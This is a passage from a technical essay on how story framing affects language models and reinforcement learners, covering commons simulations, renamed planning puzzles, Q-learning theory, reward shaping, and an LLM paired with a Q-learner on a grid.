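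The games also give the models little chance to correct a repeated mistake, because a model that keeps only its last answer between stages has no record that the documents were more useful than the witnesses. All the interventions used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and none of the three models is among the strongest of 2026. A stronger model with a record of earlier stages might depend less on the story.

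### A lake, a pasture and a river

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains another well-known set of matched stories. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a resource for up to 12 months. Depending on the story, they catch fish from a lake, graze sheep on a pasture, or run factories that pollute a river. Each resource starts at 100 units. Each month, after the players take what they want, the remainder doubles, up to 100. The game ends if the stock falls below 5.

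If each player takes 10 units a month, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and each player can earn 120 units over the year. If each takes 20 in the first month, nothing is left. The fishing and grazing prompts both give players the goal of earning as much as possible in the long run, so ruining the resource means failing at that goal.

The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted all 12 months, with five runs per story.

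| Model | Fishing | Grazing | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen 110B | 40 | 0 | 20 |

Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing is easier because the model has to track only the fish, while the other stories involve two quantities, such as sheep and grass. Two stories can therefore have identical payoffs and still differ in difficulty. The results for Claude 3 Opus don't fit this explanation well, but its 20-point difference between fishing and grazing is a difference of one run.

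The survival rates may also exaggerate the change in the players' choices, as cooperation rates can in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players make their first decision before they can talk to each other, so a story that raised each opening request from 10 units to 20 would lower the survival rate from 100% to 0%.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, added a story about housemates who have to take out trash before it makes the house unlivable. They call it mathematically equivalent to the fishing story. Five models that had ruined the lake within two months, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, survived the full year in every run of the trash story. Curvo and colleagues interpret this difference as loss aversion, a tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

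A simpler possible explanation is that the model tends to answer with large numbers. Taking 20 tons of fish harms the group, but taking out 20 units of trash helps it, so a model with this tendency would ruin the lake and keep the house clean without any aversion to losses. In the fishing game, every copy of GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons in the first month. The trash story isn't an equivalent framing, because choosing the same number has opposite consequences in the two stories.

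### The same puzzle with new names

In the investigation games, nobody knows the best mix of actions. Planning puzzles avoid this problem because a program can check every plan. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle, the player rearranges blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) took 300 of these puzzles and renamed the actions and relationships in 15 ways without changing the rules. In one version, "pick up" became "attack".

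QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, solved 96% of the puzzles with the normal names and between 5% and 47% with the new ones. It did worst when the new names suggested a different but coherent activity, such as gardening or a legal case, and better when the names were mostly unrelated. A likely reason is that a familiar activity has its own rules, which the model may follow instead of the puzzle's. Given the names "plant" and "harvest", for example, it may always plant first, even if the puzzle's rules don't require it.

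The misleading names seemed to affect the model less and less as it reasoned. Its internal representations of corresponding actions became more alike across the different sets of names. When Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted representations from late in successful attempts into the early stages of new attempts, accuracy rose from about 33% to as much as 43%. This is causal evidence that the words' old meanings had been lowering accuracy.

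With random strings, however, QwQ-32B recognized the puzzle as Blocksworld and solved it with much less reasoning, probably because it had seen a similar version in training. But in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 20 planning tasks with their normal names and none when random strings replaced the names. Renaming doesn't affect conventional planning programs because they use only the formal rules.

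These experiments measure ability rather than what a model would prefer when several actions are equally good. They show that new names can make a task harder even when the rules and the goal stay the same. If a model's behavior changes under a new story in a longer task, a researcher therefore has to ask whether the model still understands the task equally well. One check is to have the model state the rules, or predict the result of a few actions, before it starts to play.

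## When learning from reward should remove the effect of a frame

QwQ-32B partly overcame misleading names by reasoning for longer. Learning from rewards may also help, because a learner that acts, receives a reward and adjusts may correct a false impression that a story gave it. A mathematical proof gives conditions under which this works for Q-learning, and those conditions help show where a frame could still have an effect.

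### The Q-learning update

A Q-learner keeps a table with one entry, Q(x, a), for every situation x and action a. The entry estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation x and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the learner updates the entry for the action it took:

new Q(x, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(x, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(y, b)].

Here r is the reward, y is the next situation, and max Q(y, b) is the highest entry for any action b available in y. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how much a single experience changes the entry. For example, if α is 0.15, the old entry is 2, and the part in square brackets is 1, then the new entry is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 = 1.85.

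Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries converge to the true optimal values with probability 1 under certain conditions. The rewards must be bounded. The learning rates for each entry must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Most importantly, the learner must keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely. A constant rate such as 0.15 doesn't meet the condition on squares, so if the rewards are random, the entries keep fluctuating around the true values.

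The theorem holds for any starting entries. Watkins and Dayan explain why with an imaginary deck of cards. Each experience is a card, and the starting entries are on the bottom card. To value an action, the learner goes through the deck from the top, with probability α of accepting each card that matches the situation and action. It uses the starting entry only if it rejects every matching card, which becomes vanishingly unlikely as experiences accumulate.

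Two learners that start with different impressions of the same task should end with the same values, but they may still choose differently if several actions are equally good. In the disease problem, for example, a Q-learner rewarded for each survivor could choose either programme forever, because both save the same number of people on average. Learning from reward can be expected to remove only the framing effects that reduce the learner's reward.

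The proof also assumes that the learned values are stored in a table. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations, which include the neural networks inside language models. Even with a table, if the story is part of the situation x, each story has its own entries, so experience under one story doesn't correct the entries for another.

### Starting estimates

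A language model could fill in the table before learning begins, and a story could bias those starting estimates. With a learning rate of 0.15, the starting entry's weight falls to 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, after ten visits and to about 4% after 20. In a task with several steps, some bias can also return through max Q(y, b), because the entries for the next situation may still be wrong.

The bias never shrinks for an action the learner no longer tries. Suppose action A always gives 1 point and action B always gives 0.5, each choice ends the round, and the learner always picks the action with the higher entry.

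If a story makes B look too good, the entries might start at 1 for A and 2 for B. The learner tries B seven times, which lowers B's entry to 0.98, and then switches to A for good. Because of the story, it earns 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 fewer points than it would have by choosing A from the start.

If a story makes A look too bad, the entries might start at 0 for A and 0.5 for B. The learner picks B, finds that it pays exactly 0.5, and never tries A. It loses half a point in every round, however long it plays.

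Random exploration solves this problem. If the learner picks at random in 10% of rounds, it tries A in about 5% of them. Five tries, which take 100 rounds on average, raise A's entry to 0.56, enough to overtake B's. A learner that stops exploring earlier might keep choosing B indefinitely because of the story.

### A language model with the final say

In an advisor-arbiter agent, one component recommends an action and another makes the final choice. Suppose a Q-learner gives the advice and a language model, influenced by a story, replaces it in a constant share p of steps. If each replacement costs c points on average, the expected loss after n steps is

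loss = p × c × n.

With the same two actions and a replacement rate of 10%, the agent loses 50 points in 1,000 rounds and 500 in 10,000, even if every entry in the learner's table is correct. The story that made B look too good led to a total loss of only 3.5 points.

The learner can still find the correct values while the model overrides it, because the update uses the best action in the next situation rather than the one the model will choose. The overrides may even help by exposing the learner to other actions. But if the model always vetoes an action, its entry never changes. The program also has to record the action the agent took. If it instead assigns the result to the action the learner recommended, the entries will be wrong.

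The loss would grow much more slowly if the model intervened less often over time. With a replacement probability of 1/n in round n, the model would intervene on average about 7.5 times in the first 1,000 rounds and 9.8 times in the first 10,000.

### Training that keeps a model close to its starting point

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models themselves. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) sets out a common objective, which is to maximize

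average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the model before this training. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two policies are identical and increases as they become more different. A higher β keeps the model closer to π_ref. This β is not the precision from the earlier choice formula.

If a story influences the original model, it influences the reference policy too. The best policy under this objective, which *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) derives in an appendix, is

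π*(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) × exp(Q(x, a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two actions, Z(x) cancels out, which leaves

odds of the worse action after training = odds before training × exp(−Δ/β),

where Δ is the difference in value between the actions. Suppose Δ is 1, the odds of the worse action are 4 to 1 under one story, and they are even under a neutral description.

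| Penalty β | Odds of the worse action, story | Share choosing it, story | Share choosing it, neutral | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 to 1 | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 27% | 33 points |
| 0.5 | 0.54 to 1 | 35% | 12% | 23 points |
| 0.25 | 0.07 to 1 | 7% | 2% | 5 points |

The last three rows show the best policy for each β, so longer training at the same β would not improve on them. In this example, the model is still more likely to choose the worse action under the story when β is above 0.72. At a β of 1, training improves both choices but slightly widens the gap between them.

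The odds under the story are four times the neutral odds in every row. Training with a low β narrows the gap in percentage points because both shares approach zero, but the story's effect on the log-odds stays the same. If the trained model later had to choose between two actions of equal value, and the story affected the original model's choice between them in the same way, the 30-point gap would return.

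The table assumes that the story doesn't affect Q itself, which is reasonable for a single choice. For answers with several steps, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the value of a partial answer as

Q = β × ln(average of exp(r/β)),

where r is the final reward and the average is over the ways the reference policy might finish the answer. Suppose a good ending earns 1 point and a bad one earns nothing. If the reference policy finishes well half the time under the neutral description and one time in ten under the story, the same first step is worth 0.62 and 0.16 respectively at a β of 1. The story then makes a good first step look less valuable, as well as making the model less likely to take it.

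### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide a learner towards a goal, can easily change what the learner should do. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If each move towards the goal earns 3 extra points, a move forward gains 2 points and a move back loses 1. Riding back and forth then earns 1 point per round trip, so a rider with unlimited time does better by never reaching the goal. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a learner rewarded for driving towards the goal rode in circles around its starting point.

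Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Give every situation a number Φ(x), called its potential, and add

F = γΦ(y) − Φ(x)

to the reward for moving from x to y. With no discounting and a potential that rises by 3 at each position, a move forward gains 3 points and a move back loses 3. The round trip now costs 2 points, the same as without any extra reward.

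Over a whole run, each situation's potential is added when the learner arrives and subtracted when it leaves. The potentials cancel except for that of the first situation, which is the same for every policy, and any potential left at the end. If none is left at the end, the extra reward changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without more knowledge of the task, other additions to the reward may make a worse policy optimal.

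*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that a Q-learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but starts with Φ(x) added to every entry for situation x. Under the usual selection rules, the two learners also choose each action with the same probability. A story that distorts the potentials therefore acts like a set of biased starting estimates. It can slow learning, sometimes severely, but its influence should fade if the learner keeps exploring.

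In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) apply the idea to language models. A model scores how close an agent is to completing a subgoal, from 0 to 1, and the score serves as the potential. They argue that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the optimal policies. In a task with three situations, the best policy stayed the same even with potentials up to 20 times as large as the base reward. They switched the shaping off in their training experiment because scoring every step would have taken weeks, so they have no evidence about how it affects learning speed.

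But their formula doesn't fully provide the guarantee, because it uses the old subgoal to score both ends of a step, even when the agent is about to receive a new one. Suppose the model scores a situation 0.9 for the old subgoal and 0.1 for the new one. The agent gains about 0.9 on arrival but loses only 0.1 on leaving, so it keeps about 0.8 points for completing a subgoal that the model chose. A story that influences the choice of subgoals could then change the optimal policy. Scoring the arrival against the new subgoal would fix this. The final situation should also have a potential of zero. Otherwise, if runs can end in different places, the agent keeps a reward that depends on where it ends.

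### Driving lessons from a language model

Many systems add a model's scores directly to the reward. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated highway cars that learned with a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network. The simulator rewarded speed and penalized collisions. During training, Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B read the car's speed and time to collision before and after each action, then scored the action from 0 to 10. The researchers divided this score by 10 and combined it with the simulator's reward. After training, the car drove without the language model.

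These scores aren't differences in potential, so nothing cancels them later. Even a model that gave every action a 5 could change the best policy. A crash that ends the run would also end the extra points, so caution becomes more valuable.

The table shows the results on the standard highway after 50,000 training steps, with 100 test runs per car. A speed score of 0 means 20 metres per second or less, and 1 means 30 or more.

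| Scores from | How the score enters the reward | Runs without a collision | Speed score | Lane changes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | | 89% | 0.68 | 4.47 |
| Gemma | Added | 95% | 0.23 | 2.45 |
| Gemma | Averaged with the reward | 99% | 0.26 | 1.15 |
| Gemma | Centred on zero, added, total rescaled | 97% | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Qwen | Added | 91% | 0.32 | 2.07 |
| Qwen | Averaged with the reward | 57% | 0.78 | 7.83 |
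| Qwen | Centred on zero, added, total rescaled | 80% | 0.70 | 8.22 |

Cars trained with Gemma's scores drove at about 22 metres per second, compared with 27 for the car trained without a model. The scoring prompt specified about 30 when safe. When Gemma drove the car itself, it drove even more slowly and never changed lanes, so the trained cars seem to have learned its caution through the reward. Anvar and colleagues note that slow cars in this simulator meet less traffic because the other cars pull ahead, which may exaggerate the safety benefit.

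The differences between the three methods are harder to interpret. If R is the simulator's reward and s is the model's score, both between 0 and 1, averaging gives (R + s)/2. Centring gives R + s − 0.5, which ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. Rescaling it to between 0 and 1 gives (R + s)/2 again. The two methods should therefore produce the same reward, yet the Qwen cars avoided collisions in 57% of runs with one and 80% with the other.

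That 23-point difference probably comes from chance in training or in the model's scores. The paper reports one result per combination and doesn't show how much results vary between repeated training runs. Gemma's effect on speed is more convincing because it appeared with all three methods, at both training lengths and on all three test roads.

Anvar and colleagues used only one wording of the scoring prompt, so they did not test framing, but they show how a language model's scores can influence a learner that never reads a prompt. Suppose a simulator gives a reward of 0.7 for fast driving and 0.4 for slow driving. Adding the model's scores of 0.6 and 0.7 gives totals of 1.3 and 1.1, so fast driving is better. If a story about a recent accident changes the scores to 0.3 and 0.8, the totals become 1.0 and 1.2, so slow driving is better. More experience would only make the learner more certain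 that it should drive slowly.

### Predictions for an experiment

An experimenter can train learners under two frames, keep the task's own rewards the same, and measure the framing gap at several points during training. The table applies when one action is clearly better than the others.

| Where the frame enters | Framing gap with more training | Test of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates, or scores used as a potential | Disappears if the learner keeps exploring, may persist if it stops | Make the learner try every action: the gap should close |
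| Final say | Levels off while the lost reward keeps growing | Let the learner act alone: the gap should close at once |
| Reference policy | Levels off at a size that depends on β and the difference in value | Train again with a much lower β: the gap should shrink, but return for actions of equal value |
| Scores added directly to the reward | Persists, and may grow as the learner adapts to the scores | Remove the scores and continue training: the gap should close gradually |

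A gap that shrinks and then levels off could have more than one cause. The gridworld agent in the next section, for example, is a hybrid of a language model and a Q-learner, so a story might affect both the starting estimates and the final choices. Test rounds in which the learner acts alone would separate these effects, because any remaining gap would have to come from the learner's estimates.

Each frame also needs several training runs with different random seeds. The Qwen cars differed by 23 points under the same frame, so a gap of that size between single runs with different frames would be weak evidence that the frame still had an effect after training.

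## A language model paired with a Q-learner

In an advisor-arbiter agent, the language model makes the final decision at every step, so a frame can affect each one. Tuladhar and Kinney-Lang (2026) built such an agent in *A platform for investigating prompt framing as interface parameters in foundation models* and ran it under more than a dozen descriptions of its role, with the same rewards each time. Tuladhar, Minhas and colleagues (2025) had described a preliminary version, also combining a language model with a Q-learner, in *Narrative-Guided Reinforcement Learning*.

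### One step on the grid

The agent moves around a grid of 9 × 9 cells. It starts in the centre and has 81 moves to reach the top-right corner, which is eight moves away if nothing is in the way. Obstacles fill about a quarter of the cells, placed at random but always leaving a route to the goal. The agent loses 1 point when it moves to a free cell. If it tries to move into an obstacle or the edge of the grid, it loses 10 points and stays where it was. Reaching the goal earns 100 points and ends the attempt, or episode.

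At each step, a Q-learner looks up the current cell in its table and recommends a move up, down, left or right. The language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then receives a prompt with its role, the contents of the four neighbouring cells, and the recommendation, which is described as coming from a system that learns from experience. The model writes a short report and chooses a move. The agent makes that move, and the program updates the table entry for that move even if the Q-learner recommended a different move.

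The language model has no memory of earlier steps, so only the table carries experience forward. Its entries start at random values between 0 and 0.1, the learning rate is 0.15 and the discount factor is 0.95. Suppose the entries for one cell are 0.08 for up, 0.05 for right, and less for the other two moves. The Q-learner recommends up, but the language model sees an obstacle there and goes right. If the best entry in the next cell is 0.06, the entry for right becomes

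0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × (−1 + 0.95 × 0.06) ≈ −0.10.

The entry for up is still 0.08 because the agent never tried that move, so the Q-learner will favour up again the next time the agent reaches this cell. A single collision would have prevented this by lowering the entry to about −1.4. The language model can therefore keep the Q-learner from learning about obstacles by steering around them, and the same useless recommendation can recur until the value of reaching the goal raises another entry above the one for up.

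### What each component contributes

Tuladhar and Kinney-Lang first compared the hybrid with a Q-learner alone and a language model alone in 25 random layouts, giving each agent ten episodes per layout. The hybrid reached the goal more often than the Q-learner (p < 0.001) and the language model (p < 0.05). It also did better on grids of 7 × 7, 11 × 11 and 13 × 13 cells, and in runs of 25 episodes.

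The hybrid has more information than either of the other agents. On its own, the Q-learner receives only its current cell as input, so it can discover obstacles only by hitting them. It also has to carry out its own random moves, which make up 95% of its choices in the first episode. The language model on its own is given the positions of adjacent obstacles but has no record of where it has been, so it may move back and forth between the same few cells.

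Two further tests replaced the advice given to the language model, one with random recommendations and the other with the word "None" in the recommendation field. Both versions did worse than the full hybrid, so the content of the advice matters as well as its presence in the prompt.

Early in training, the advice probably helps by keeping track of which moves the agent has tried from each cell. Trying a move once at that stage pushes its table entry below zero, while entries for untried moves stay between 0 and 0.1, so untried moves rank higher. This helps less next to obstacles, for the reason given above.

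Information about the goal spreads more slowly. The first time the agent reaches the goal, only the entry for its last move rises, to about 15. If it takes the same direct route again, the entry for the second-to-last move rises too. On an eight-move route, the goal reward would not affect the first move's entry until the eighth success.

The language model's contribution beyond avoiding obstacles is less clear. A simple program could follow the Q-learner's advice unless the way is blocked, and step onto the goal whenever the goal is adjacent. If that program did as well as the hybrid, the language model's general knowledge would add little in this task.

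Changing the learning rate, discount factor, exploration schedule, sampling temperature or language model made only a modest difference to the hybrid's success.

### Theseus, Dolores and a caregiver's child

The framing experiments used 25 new worlds. Every frame was tried in the same layouts with the same starting tables, so no frame had easier worlds than another. The format of the observations and answers also stayed the same.

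Some of the frames resemble real uses of robots, such as controlling a wheelchair through a brain-computer interface. Others come from fiction. One features Theseus, the Greek hero who enters a labyrinth, and another features Dolores, an android from the television series *Westworld*, in a laboratory maze. In a third set, a caregiver helps someone in a wheelchair, and the frames differ only in the word for that person.

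| Frame | Compared with | Success rate and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair control module, first responder or caregiver | Direct instructions | Similar or slightly worse |
| Theseus in a labyrinth | Direct instructions | Lower (p < 0.05) |
| Dolores in a laboratory maze | Direct instructions | Higher (p < 0.01) |
| Caregiver helping their child | Caregiver helping "an individual" | Higher (p < 0.05) |
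| Caregiver helping a neighbour, classmate, friend, cousin, sibling or spouse | Caregiver helping "an individual" | Modest increases, none reported as significant |

The article's text reports each effect's direction and p-value but not the success rates, and a p-value doesn't show how large an effect is. Success rate and reward are also closely related because reaching the goal earns 100 points, so a higher reward adds little evidence beyond the higher success rate.

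The caregiver variants make the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the relationship, but the evidence for the effect of "child" is fairly weak. Tuladhar and Kinney-Lang used Dunnett's test, which corrects for comparing several frames with one baseline. Their figures show four groups of frames: navigation roles, stories, family relationships and other relationships. If they tested each group separately and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about 19%. They also warn that the caregiver experiment may be too small to detect small effects.

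Running the baseline prompt a second time in every world would show how much the results vary when the framing stays the same. This matters because the sampling temperature was 0.5 and many of the recommendations were random.

The Dolores agent also took shorter routes when it reached the goal, but closer relationships in the caregiver variants did not produce shorter routes. Average route length can mislead because it leaves out failed episodes. Suppose one agent reaches the goal five times in 20 moves each, while another does the same and also reaches it three more times in 60 moves each. The second agent is better, but its average route is 35 moves instead of 20.

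### The story or the instructions

It is also unclear whether the stories caused the Dolores and Theseus results. Tuladhar and Kinney-Lang changed some of the instructions to suit each story, so the Dolores prompt may have contained better advice for crossing a grid.

Changing the instructions alone can substantially affect how well a language model performs. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), a language model defended a simulated computer network. Repeatedly revising the instructions for reasoning through each decision raised the model's average reward by about 35%. The revised prompt explained how to prioritize threats, for example by considering how important each computer was.

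*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of a role from that of an instruction. In its test, a language model generated safety penalties, and a reinforcement learner trained on them. Removing the sentence "you are an expert Python coder" made only a marginal difference to the learner, while the instruction to be "a little more conservative" had a noticeable effect on safety. The role has little to do with safety, though, so this doesn't show that roles are generally harmless.

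The grid experiment could separate the effect of the story from that of the instructions by combining each story with each set of instructions. Tuladhar and Kinney-Lang report their results as measurements and do not claim to know why a role helps or hurts.

### Why ten episodes can't show whether the effect lasts

The Q-learner's advice was still largely random during the framing experiments. The chance of a random recommendation starts at 95% and falls by a tenth after each episode, so in the tenth episode it is

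0.95 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 37%.

The Q-learner's exploration rate, the share of its recommendations that are random, averages about 62% over the ten episodes. It would not fall to its minimum of 10% until episode 23. Even then, the other recommendations would be good only if the Q-table contained good estimates.

The framing results are averages over all ten episodes, so they don't show whether the gap between frames was growing or shrinking. Tuladhar and Kinney-Lang chose a short run partly to study early behavior and partly because language models are expensive to run. The longer, 25-episode runs they describe compare the hybrid with its two components.

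The article's text also reports framing results only for the hybrid. To find out whether the Q-learner reduces the effect of a frame, an experimenter would need to measure the effect with the language model alone. For example, if Dolores beat Theseus by 10 percentage points in the hybrid, the Q-learner might be reducing an effect that was 20 points with the language model alone, or increasing one that was 5.

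Adding a Q-learner can increase the framing effect because the frame influences which actions the Q-learner learns from. Two agents may start with identical Q-tables, but if one frame leads the language model to go up and the other leads it to go right, the program updates different entries. The agents then receive different advice, which can make their choices differ more.

The language model has no memory, so the role affects each step separately, and earlier answers can't strengthen its influence as they might in a conversation. Tuladhar and Kinney-Lang note that framing effects might persist or change in an agent that remembers its previous observations and decisions.

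### Other learners that take guidance from text

In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) gave learners different instructions under the same rewards and trained them for much longer. The instructions tell the learner how to play, so they aren't frames in the sense used here, but the study shows how text can have a lasting influence on a reward-based learner.

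One task is a game for two players, Alice and Bob, with five balls, each worth +1 or −1. Alice can see the values and says a number from 1 to 5. Bob can't see the values, and either picks a ball or ends the game. After Bob picks a ball, its value becomes −1. Many codes score equally well, since "three" could mean ball 3 or ball 5 as long as both players use the same code. Ordinary Q-learning produced different codes depending on the random seed.

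Hu and Sadigh then gave a language model the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner" and used its answers to guide Bob. When choosing an action, Bob maximized

Q + λ ln p,

where p is the probability the language model gave the action and λ is the strength of its influence. With λ = 0.25, an action that the model considers nine times as likely as another gets an advantage of 0.25 × ln 9 ≈ 0.55 points. This is enough to break a tie, but the model would have to consider an action about 55 times as likely to make up for a full point of reward. In all ten training runs, Bob learned to pick the ball Alice named and to stop when she repeated a number.

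Another experiment used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour or rank. One instruction was to play cards after a hint about their colour, and the other was to play cards after a hint about their rank. Out of a maximum of 25, the Q-learners scored 23.78 with the colour instruction, 23.92 with the rank instruction and 23.96 with neither. Each instructed learner relied mainly on the type of hint named in its instruction.

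These results fit the prediction that learning from reward removes only those effects of text that reduce the learner's reward. The two Hanabi strategies score about equally well, so training on reward does little to move the learner away from the one it was instructed to use.

The timing of the guidance also matters. When Hu and Sadigh added the language model's preferences to Q-learners that had already finished training, the learners scored worse when paired with copies of themselves. A learner that receives the guidance during training can adapt its other choices to that guidance. The Q-learner on the grid doesn't adapt in this way, because its update doesn't use the language model's likely choices.

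A character trait can also keep affecting choices after long training. In *Persona Dynamics*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Q-learners to play text adventure games. A separate classifier predicted whether each possible action fitted a personality trait, and the program raised or lowered the action's value accordingly. The trait influenced choices through the classifier rather than through a prompt.

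Over the last 50 episodes in 15 games, agents that favoured openness to experience averaged 6.5 points, agents with no personality averaged 5.6, and agents that avoided openness averaged 4.4. The difference between high and low openness was 2.1 points, compared with at most 0.7 for any of the other seven traits. Open agents explored more, which these games tend to reward. The classifier adjusted the values throughout, so more experience didn't remove its influence.

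Other designs limit the language model's control over the agent. In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (2024), a Q-learner crosses a grid that contains objects such as vases. A language model, in the role of "a socially and morally aware person", rates the consequences of touching each neighbouring object from −10 to 10. A rating of −3 for touching a vase gives the agent a 30% chance of avoiding that move. If a different role led the model to rate the same vase −6, the chance would be 60%, so an experimenter could measure part of the framing effect from the ratings alone.

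*Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics* (2024) describes a system that uses a language model's hints in its Q-learning updates but doesn't give the model the final decision. Its designers argue that later experience can correct bad hints. The system is a useful comparison for the grid agent because the same misleading story could lead the language model to give a bad hint here but veto an action in the grid agent.

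### Testing every frame with and without the learner

The missing experiment would run every frame under each of the conditions below, in the same worlds, until the Q-learner's estimates stopped changing.

| Who chooses the move | Advice | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | None, with no advice field | The framing gap without a learner |
| Language model | Random | The effect of receiving advice that contains no information |
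| Language model | From a Q-learner that is still learning | How the gap changes with experience |
| Language model | From a fully trained table that stays fixed | Whether the frame still matters when the advice is good |
| Q-learner | Not applicable | Whether training under different frames produced different tables |

The learner's effect is the framing gap in the first condition minus the gap in the third. Success rates close to 100% could make the result look too favourable, so the experimenter should also measure how many points each agent loses compared with the best possible route, which a program can calculate for any layout.

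Swapping tables between frames would show how the effect arises. If Theseus did as well as Dolores with the table trained under Dolores, the difference would come from the Q-learner's experience. If Theseus still did worse, the frame would be affecting the language model's choices directly.

The platform records every override, a step where the language model rejects the recommendation, but the article reports no override rates. A single rate would be hard to interpret because about 71% of recommendations in the first episode differ from the table's own best move, so frequent overrides could reflect good judgment. The experimenter should separately count overrides that gain points, those that lose points and those that make no difference. The third group could be large, since a grid without obstacles has 70 equally short routes from the centre to the corner. Refusals to move into a visible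 obstacle also need their own count because they can continue throughout training, as explained earlier.

The constant learning rate would not prevent convergence, because the grid's rewards and movements are not random. To keep the language model from permanently ruling out some moves, the experimenter could have the agent make a small share of its moves at random, without consulting the language model, and turn this off during the test episodes.

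The experiment could require far fewer language-model calls than it seems to. Because the language model has no memory, it can receive only a limited number of different prompts in each world. With about 60 free cells besides the goal and four possible recommendations, there are about 240 prompts per frame. Running each prompt 20 times would take about 4,800 calls per frame, about as many as 60 full-length episodes would need. The experimenter could then use the recorded answers to simulate thousands of episodes without running the language model again. Hu and Sadigh similarly computed the language model's answers for Hanabi before training began.

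This shortcut would fail if the language model had a record of its route, because the number of possible prompts would grow with every step. A test with memory would still be useful, since a record of visited cells could replace part of the Q-learner's advice. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a prompt that instructs a language model on a grid to use its list of visited locations to find unexplored areas. Adding such a list to every frame, with and without the Q-learner, would show whether the learner changes the framing effect by supplying knowledge of the rewards or just by indicating where the model has been.

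## Models that learn from reward in the prompt or through training

In the grid experiment, a separate Q-learner kept track of the rewards. A language model can also learn from rewards itself. It can read a record of its past rewards in the prompt, or developers can use rewards to change its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Rewards might correct a frame's influence on the current task but leave the model just as easily misled by the next frame. A frame present during training might also shape what the model learns.

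### Buttons and advertisements

The simplest test of learning within a prompt is a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The player repeatedly chooses among several options without knowing their average rewards, and after each choice sees only the reward from that option. Sticking with the best option so far earns points now, but a player who never tries the others may miss a better one.

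Standard algorithms deal with this by favouring options they have rarely tried. One of them, upper confidence bound (UCB), picks the option with the highest value of

average reward + C × √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the player has tried the option, and C sets the size of the bonus. Suppose C is 0.5 and 20 rounds have passed. An option that averaged 0.6 over 16 tries scores 0.82, and one that averaged 0.5 over 4 tries scores 0.93, so UCB picks the less familiar option. The formula contains no words, so a story or a name can't affect the choice.

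In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In their main task, one of five options gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four did so 40% of the time. The prompt described the options either as buttons to press or as advertisements to show to users. Some prompts used neutral wording, while others suggested balancing exploration against exploitation. Combining these variations with different ways of presenting the history and requesting the answer produced 32 prompt designs.

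In 5 of 10 runs with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best option in the last 50 of 100 rounds. With only the suggestion to explore added, this happened in 7 of 10 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It happened in none of the 10 runs with the one successful prompt, which combined the button setting and the suggestion with a summary of each option's results and a request to reason step by step. The main comparison did not include a neutral version of that prompt, so it can't show whether the suggestion was necessary.

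The suggestion is advice, so it isn't an equivalent framing. Switching from buttons to advertisements comes closer to changing only the story, and the models' failures to explore were much the same in both settings. But GPT-4 played each advertisement prompt only three times, far too few to measure a framing gap.

### When an option's name outweighs its rewards

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested the effects of both the task's setting and the options' names. In the simplest version, three options gave fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25 points, so trying an option once was enough to learn its value. The prompt presented the task as a plain bandit problem, a choice of fields to farm or a choice of clothing to recommend. The options had either random names, such as "f4tjo5", or meaningful ones. The meaningful names were either helpful, where "Highest" gave 75 points and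 "Lowest" gave 25, or misleading, where those two rewards were swapped.

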